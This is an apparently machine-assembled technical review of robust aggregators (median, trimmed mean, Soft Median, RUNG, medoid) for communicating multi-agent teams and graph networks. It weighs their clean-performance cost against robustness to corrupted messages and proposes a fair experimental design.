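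An attacker can learn to get past a known filter, so R-MACRL treats the attacker and filter as opponents in a zero-sum game. It keeps a growing set of attackers and filters and trains new ones against those already in the set, which makes the filter less likely to overfit to a single attacker. Xue and colleagues report that R-MACRL makes several communication methods significantly more robust. DMAC also uses a learned adversary, but its adversary blocks channels rather than falsifying messages.

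Yu and colleagues doubt that restoring messages is practical, since a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know. This objection is decisive if an attacker replaces the whole message. In R-MACRL, the attacker adds a disturbance to the original message or mixes the two, and the attacker's training penalises large changes, so part of the original can survive. R-MACRL's filter, like ADMAC's estimator, is trained separately from the message encoders. It can make an existing code safer to use, but it doesn't train the senders to learn a more redundant one.

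## Clean performance compared with mean aggregation

When no sender is corrupted, a robust aggregator brings no benefit and can reduce the team's reward in three ways. The combined message may be a noisier estimate of something that all the agents measure, in which case extra senders reduce the noise. The message may lack information that a mean would have kept, which a different code can restore. Or training may miss a good code because the gradient is sparse, in which case better training helps. Because the remedies differ, a designer can't decide what to change from the total drop in reward alone.

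### Statistical noise

Suppose every agent measures the same quantity with an independent error and sends its reading unchanged. An aggregator's efficiency is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the aggregator. When the number of senders $n$ is large, the median's variance is approximately $1/(4nf(0)^2)$, where $f(0)$ is the density of the errors at their centre. For normal errors with variance $\sigma^2$, this is $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$. The mean's variance is $\sigma^2/n$, so the median's efficiency is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64.

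Small teams lose slightly less accuracy than large ones when they replace the mean with a median or trimmed mean. The National Bureau of Standards' *Tables Describing Small-Sample Properties of the Mean, Median, Standard Deviation* (1963) give the median of five normal values a standard deviation 1.1976 times that of the mean, an efficiency of 0.70. For a trimmed mean with weights $c$ on the sorted values, the variance is $\sigma^2 c^\top V c$, where $V$ is the covariance matrix of five sorted standard normal values. Dixon (1957) pointed out that such variances are easy to compute for samples of up to 20, because the moments of the sorted values were already available. With $k=1$ the variance is $0.227\sigma^2$, an efficiency of 0.88. The median of five readings is about as accurate as the mean of 3.5 readings, and the trimmed mean is about as accurate as the mean of 4.4.

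Heavy tails reverse the order. The double-exponential density, $\tfrac12 e^{-|x|}$, has a sharp peak and produces large errors more often than a normal density does. Calculated efficiencies for both kinds of error, with the trimmed mean dropping 20% of the values at each end, are:

| Senders | Errors | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | normal | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| many | normal | 0.87 | 0.64 |
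| 5 | double-exponential | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| many | double-exponential | 1.54 | 2.00 |

In a small team, the median can make large errors more often than the mean, even when its variance is lower. For five double-exponential values, the Bureau's tables show that the mean gives narrower confidence limits at the 98% and 99% levels. The median is wrong by more than $t$ whenever three of the five readings are wrong by more than $t$ in the same direction, and the probability of this falls roughly as $e^{-3t}$. The mean is wrong by that much only if the errors add up to more than $5t$, and the probability of this falls roughly as $e^{-5t}$. If a rare large error causes a collision, the mean may be the safer choice even though its typical error is larger.

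Even when all sensors are honest, a small share of noisier readings can make the median and trimmed mean more accurate than the mean. Suppose most readings have normal errors, but a few come from agents in bad light and have errors three times as large. In a large team, the median becomes more accurate than the mean once these noisier readings make up about 10% of the total. The 20% trimmed mean does so at a little over 2%.

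### Lost information in a counting task

Suppose five agents look for a target, and the team must know how many can see it. Each agent sends 1 if it sees the target and 0 if not.

| Agents that see the target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With five agents, the mean gives the exact number that see the target, while the median shows only whether a majority do, and the trimmed mean does not distinguish 0 from 1 or 4 from 5. If each agent sees the target independently with probability one half, the best possible receiver identifies the correct count 62.5% of the time with the median and 93.75% with the trimmed mean. If all six counts are equally likely, as can happen when the agents' views overlap, these figures fall to 33% and 67%.

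Longer messages don't help if the agents share an encoder that sees only the bit. Every sender then transmits one of two values in each coordinate, and the median is the value that the majority sent. The agents need to behave differently from one another. If they know their identities, the fragile balanced code transmits all five bits through a median. Without identities, each agent could add random noise to its bit, independently in each coordinate. If the noise is about as large as the difference between 0 and 1, the median rises by about 0.2, on average, for each additional agent that sees the target. The receiver can average over coordinates, but it needs dozens of them to distinguish neighbouring counts reliably.

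A simpler solution for yes-or-no facts is for the receiver to round every incoming value to 0 or 1 and take the mean. One corrupted sender can then change the count by at most one, and the receiver can always work out the majority from the count, so a median of bits has no advantage over a mean of rounded bits. Rounding has a derivative of zero, so training would need a straight-through estimator or a smooth substitute for the rounding step. Real-valued messages would lose detail if rounded this coarsely, so they still require a choice between mean and median.

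How much losing the count matters depends on the task. A team that must send exactly two agents to a target needs the count, while a team that moves when most members agree only needs to know what the majority favors.

### Harder optimisation

A team that communicates through a median may perform badly because the median discards information or because training failed to find a good code, and the final reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Bozyigit (2026), in *Beyond Weighted Summation*, tried to avoid this kind of training failure in ordinary image classifiers. A standard neuron in these classifiers sums weighted features of one image, rather than messages from separate senders. Bozyigit replaced the sum with a learned blend of the sum and a nonlinear average, because a purely nonlinear neuron might be harder to optimise.

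One of the nonlinear averages, F-Mean, gives each weighted input $z_i$ a weight proportional to $\ln(1+e^{z_i})^p$, where the network learns $p$. The other, Gaussian Support, gives more weight to inputs that are close to many others. A three-way blend combines both with the sum. Bozyigit tested the blends in a small fully connected network and in the last part of a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 image set. The noisy test adds random noise to the images. Accuracy is in percent:

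| Aggregation in the neuron | Small network, clean | Convolutional, clean | Convolutional, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 52.30 | 87.33 | 77.73 |
| Sum and F-Mean | 55.17 | 87.61 | 78.41 |
| Sum and Gaussian Support | 54.30 | 86.60 | 77.33 |
| All three | 55.21 | 86.37 | 77.52 |

The blends trained without difficulty, and in the small network they improved clean accuracy by two to three points. In the convolutional network, the differences are about one point or less, and the results include no measure of spread between runs. Bozyigit calls the three-way network the most robust because it keeps 89.8% of its clean accuracy under noise, compared with 89.0% for the standard network. But the three-way network is less accurate than the standard network both with and without noise, and its ratio is higher only because the gap is larger without noise. A study of communicating agents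 should report the clean and noisy rewards rather than their ratio.

The learned value of $p$ started at 1 and ended between 0.43 and 0.50. Any positive $p$ gives larger inputs more weight, and $p=0$ weights all inputs equally, so training moved the aggregation towards the plain mean without reaching it. Bozyigit interprets this as a preference for suppressing extreme inputs, but a move towards the mean is not evidence of a preference for something like a median. Bozyigit tested neither a median nor a trimmed mean.

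A team could train message encoders through the blend $\alpha A_{\text{trimmed}} + (1-\alpha)A_{\text{mean}}$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 so that every sender gets some gradient early on. The weight $\alpha$ would have to reach 1 before deployment, because any share of the mean brings the breakdown point back to $1/n$. At $\alpha=0.75$, a corrupted value of 900 in the running example moves the output to 46. As with soft sorting, the encoders might come to rely on the mean while it is in the blend.

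### Clean accuracy in graph networks

The most relevant measurements of clean performance lost relative to mean aggregation come from graph networks. Evidence from point-cloud networks is weaker because the median's high clean accuracy there came with ineffective adversarial training. Ablated Message Ensemble, which does involve agents, earned more clean reward when each agent used more messages at a time, so discarding messages can reduce clean reward.

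*Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses hard coordinate-wise medians and trimmed means in graph networks that classify each paper in a citation graph by combining its features with those of the papers it is linked to. With the usual weighted mean, adding a single link could change the predicted class of 79.6% of the papers in the Cora dataset, while deleting one could do so for only 14.3%. Chen and colleagues report that the median and trimmed mean improved robustness "without sacrificing predictive accuracy".

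A node in this version of Cora combines about five vectors on average, including its own, which is similar to the number in a small team. The content is very different, though, because linked papers usually belong to the same class, so their vectors already resemble a repetition code before any training. A median loses little in that case. The result is therefore a reasonable guide for agents that see much the same thing, but not for agents that communicate because they see different things.

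The Soft Median of Geisler and colleagues had a measurable clean cost on Cora ML, a related citation dataset. They tested it in two kinds of network, both of which also use information from papers several links away. One extends the graph with weighted links to such papers, a step called graph diffusion. The other, PPRGo, combines them in a single aggregation step. The attack could change up to 10% of the links. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over three random seeds:

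| Network | Aggregator | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph network | weighted sum | 82.7 | 64.5 |
| With graph diffusion | weighted sum | 84.2 | 67.4 |
| With graph diffusion | Soft Median | 82.4 | 75.2 |
| PPRGo | weighted sum | 82.6 | 70.0 |
| PPRGo | Soft Median | 82.1 | 77.0 |

With graph diffusion, the Soft Median lowers accuracy by 1.8 points without an attack and raises it by 7.8 points under attack. It therefore has higher expected accuracy if attacks occur more than about 19% of the time. In PPRGo, the loss is 0.5 points, the gain is 7.0 points, and the threshold is about 7%. These thresholds are probably too low, because Geisler and colleagues designed the attack against the plain network and then transferred it to the others. An attack designed against the Soft Median could reduce the gain.

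The measured loss in clean performance also depends on the baseline. If the Soft Median with diffusion were compared with the plain network, the drop would be only 0.3 points, because the benefit of diffusion would offset most of the loss. Geisler and colleagues also chose the temperature by grid search, and a high temperature turns the Soft Median into a mean, so a small drop may mean that the search produced an aggregator close to the mean.

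### Bias in median-like layers

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) examines why the Soft Median and similar layers fail under heavier attacks. It treats these layers as approximate solutions to the same optimisation problem, which penalises the distance between neighbouring vectors in proportion to its size. As with the Huber penalty, a false neighbour's influence doesn't shrink with distance, so the error accumulates as the attacker adds more false neighbours.

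The size of this bias is easy to calculate for an ordinary median. Suppose the honest values follow a standard normal distribution and a fraction $\epsilon$ of all values are corrupted and lie far above them. In a large sample, the median is then

$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the normal value below which a given fraction lies. The median moves by 0.32 standard deviations at $\epsilon=0.2$ and by 0.97 at $\epsilon=0.4$, so it is well off the honest centre long before it breaks down.

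This bias disappears without corrupted senders if the honest messages are symmetric around their centre. If they are skewed, the median differs from the mean even in a clean team. For exponentially distributed messages with mean 1, the median of many messages is about 0.69. The receiver policy can learn to correct a constant difference, but not one that varies with conditions it can't observe.

The remedy that Hou and colleagues propose is a penalty that stops growing at a distance $\gamma$:

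$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & y<\gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & y\ge\gamma \end{cases} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad W(y)=\max\left(0,\;\frac1y-\frac1\gamma\right)$$

The RUNG network repeatedly computes a weighted average of each node's neighbours and the node's own original features, using $W$ to weight the neighbours. At $\gamma=3$, a neighbour's weight is 0.67 at distance 1, 0.17 at distance 2, and zero at distance 3 or more.

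RUNG was much more accurate than the Soft Median under attack. When an attacker could change as many links as the target node had, accuracy on Cora ML was 46.7% with the Soft Median and 70.7% with RUNG. With twice that budget, accuracy was 8.7% with the Soft Median and 69.3% with RUNG. A network that ignored all links, and so used no information from a node's neighbours, was more accurate than either method, at 72.6% with both budgets.

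Hou and colleagues chose the most robust settings for RUNG among those that changed clean accuracy by less than about 1%, so the loss in clean accuracy is small partly by design. In their test over the whole graph, RUNG's clean accuracy is 84.6%, compared with 85.0% for an ordinary graph network. APPNP is a closer comparison because RUNG with a quadratic penalty is exactly APPNP. APPNP reached 86.3%, 1.7 points above RUNG. The network without links scored 65.0%, so using the links gained APPNP 21.3 points, and RUNG lost about 8% of that gain.

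Two properties of the remedy would matter more for agents. First, an honest sender whose message lies beyond $\gamma$ gets zero weight, just as a false neighbour does, and Hou and colleagues note that a small $\gamma$ can slightly reduce clean performance. Second, for scalar messages with no term for the receiver's own features, the total penalty curves downwards everywhere between neighbouring messages, so its minimum is always at one of the messages and the whole gradient again goes to a single sender.

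### The medoid in multi-agent reinforcement learning

In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues (2022) trained eight reinforcement-learning agents on simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run. Even without an attack, agents using the Soft Medoid earned a higher average reward than agents using the mean or the coordinate-wise median and agents that didn't cooperate. This result might seem to show that robust aggregation doesn't reduce performance when there is no attack.

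However, these agents share network parameters rather than messages. Each agent works alone in its own copy of the environment, updates its network, and then combines the result with its neighbours' networks. The agents don't share their observations, and no gradient passes through the aggregator. The experiment pools what several agents have learned on similar tasks, so the counting problem can't arise.

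The comparison between aggregators is also weaker than it looks. Each agent combines only two or three networks, including its own, and four of the eight agents combine two. With two inputs, the usual median is their average. The Soft Medoid is also their average, at any temperature, because each input is the same distance from the other. The mean, median and Soft Medoid are therefore identical for half of the agents, and the differences in reward must come from the other four or from chance.

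### Designing a fair test

A direct test would train one set of teams through a mean, another through a trimmed mean and a third through a median. It would then deploy every trained team with all three aggregators and no corrupted senders. Only three sets of teams need full training to fill nine cells, and each cell answers a different question:

| Trained with | Deployed with mean | Deployed with trimmed mean | Deployed with median |
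|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The reference for all other cells | How much the averaging code depends on a few extreme messages | How much of the averaging code survives without the rest of the distribution |
| Trimmed mean | What the dropped messages would have added | The full clean cost of the trimmed mean | Whether the middle message alone would have been enough |
| Median | What all the other messages would have added | What the messages nearest the median would have added | The full clean cost of the median |

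Swapping the aggregator also gives the receiver policy values it was not trained on. In the balanced code, for example, a mean returns one fifth of each private number. The information is intact, but a receiver that has not been retrained would act on the wrong number. The experimenter should therefore fill the table twice, once with the receiver unchanged and once after retraining it with the encoders fixed. The difference between the two versions measures the loss caused by the receiver's unfamiliarity with the new values, and the loss that remains after retraining is due to the code and the aggregator. This separation is cleanest with a single round of communication, because in later rounds the fixed encoders would also receive unfamiliar inputs.

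Even the retrained table can't show whether a loss in the bottom right cell comes from lost information or failed optimisation. To find out, the experimenter can start some median teams from a code known to work, such as the balanced code in the counting task with identities. If these teams keep a higher reward than median teams that started from scratch, the information could have passed through the median, but training failed to find a code that gets it through. The experimenter can check the effect of noise separately in a task where five agents measure one quantity with normal errors and send one number each. Any loss there beyond what the efficiencies of 0.88 and 0.70 imply must have another cause.

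Each aggregator needs its own tuning, with the same number of trials, because settings that suit a mean would put the median, with its noisier gradient, at a disadvantage. Comparing the teams after an equal number of episodes and again when all of them have stopped improving would also help, since a median team that catches up has only learned more slowly. The test should include a team that doesn't communicate, so that the loss in clean performance relative to the mean can be expressed as a share of the improvement that communication provides.

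Reinforcement learning results vary a great deal between random seeds. If the final reward has a standard deviation of $s$ across seeds, detecting a difference of $\delta$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about $16s^2/\delta^2$ runs per aggregator. For $s=5$ percentage points, a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs, and a difference of 2 points takes 100. The individual runs are also worth publishing, because if most teams trained with the median match those trained with the mean and a few never learn to communicate, averaging the rewards makes it look as if the median moderately lowers every team's reward.

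The most important variable is how much the agents' observations overlap. The experimenter should keep the amount that each agent sees constant and change only how much of it the others also see, because otherwise the agents also become better or worse at acting alone. In a simple version, agent $j$ observes

$$x_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,p_j$$

where $z$ is common to all the agents, $p_j$ is private, and all of these are independent standard normal values. The team has to report the average of the five observations. If the agents send $x_j$ unchanged and the receiver reports the combined value, the mean makes no error, the trimmed mean has a squared error of $0.027(1-\rho)$ and the median has one of $0.087(1-\rho)$. At $\rho=1$, all agents see the same thing and the three aggregators return the same value, so any gap that remains there must come from training.
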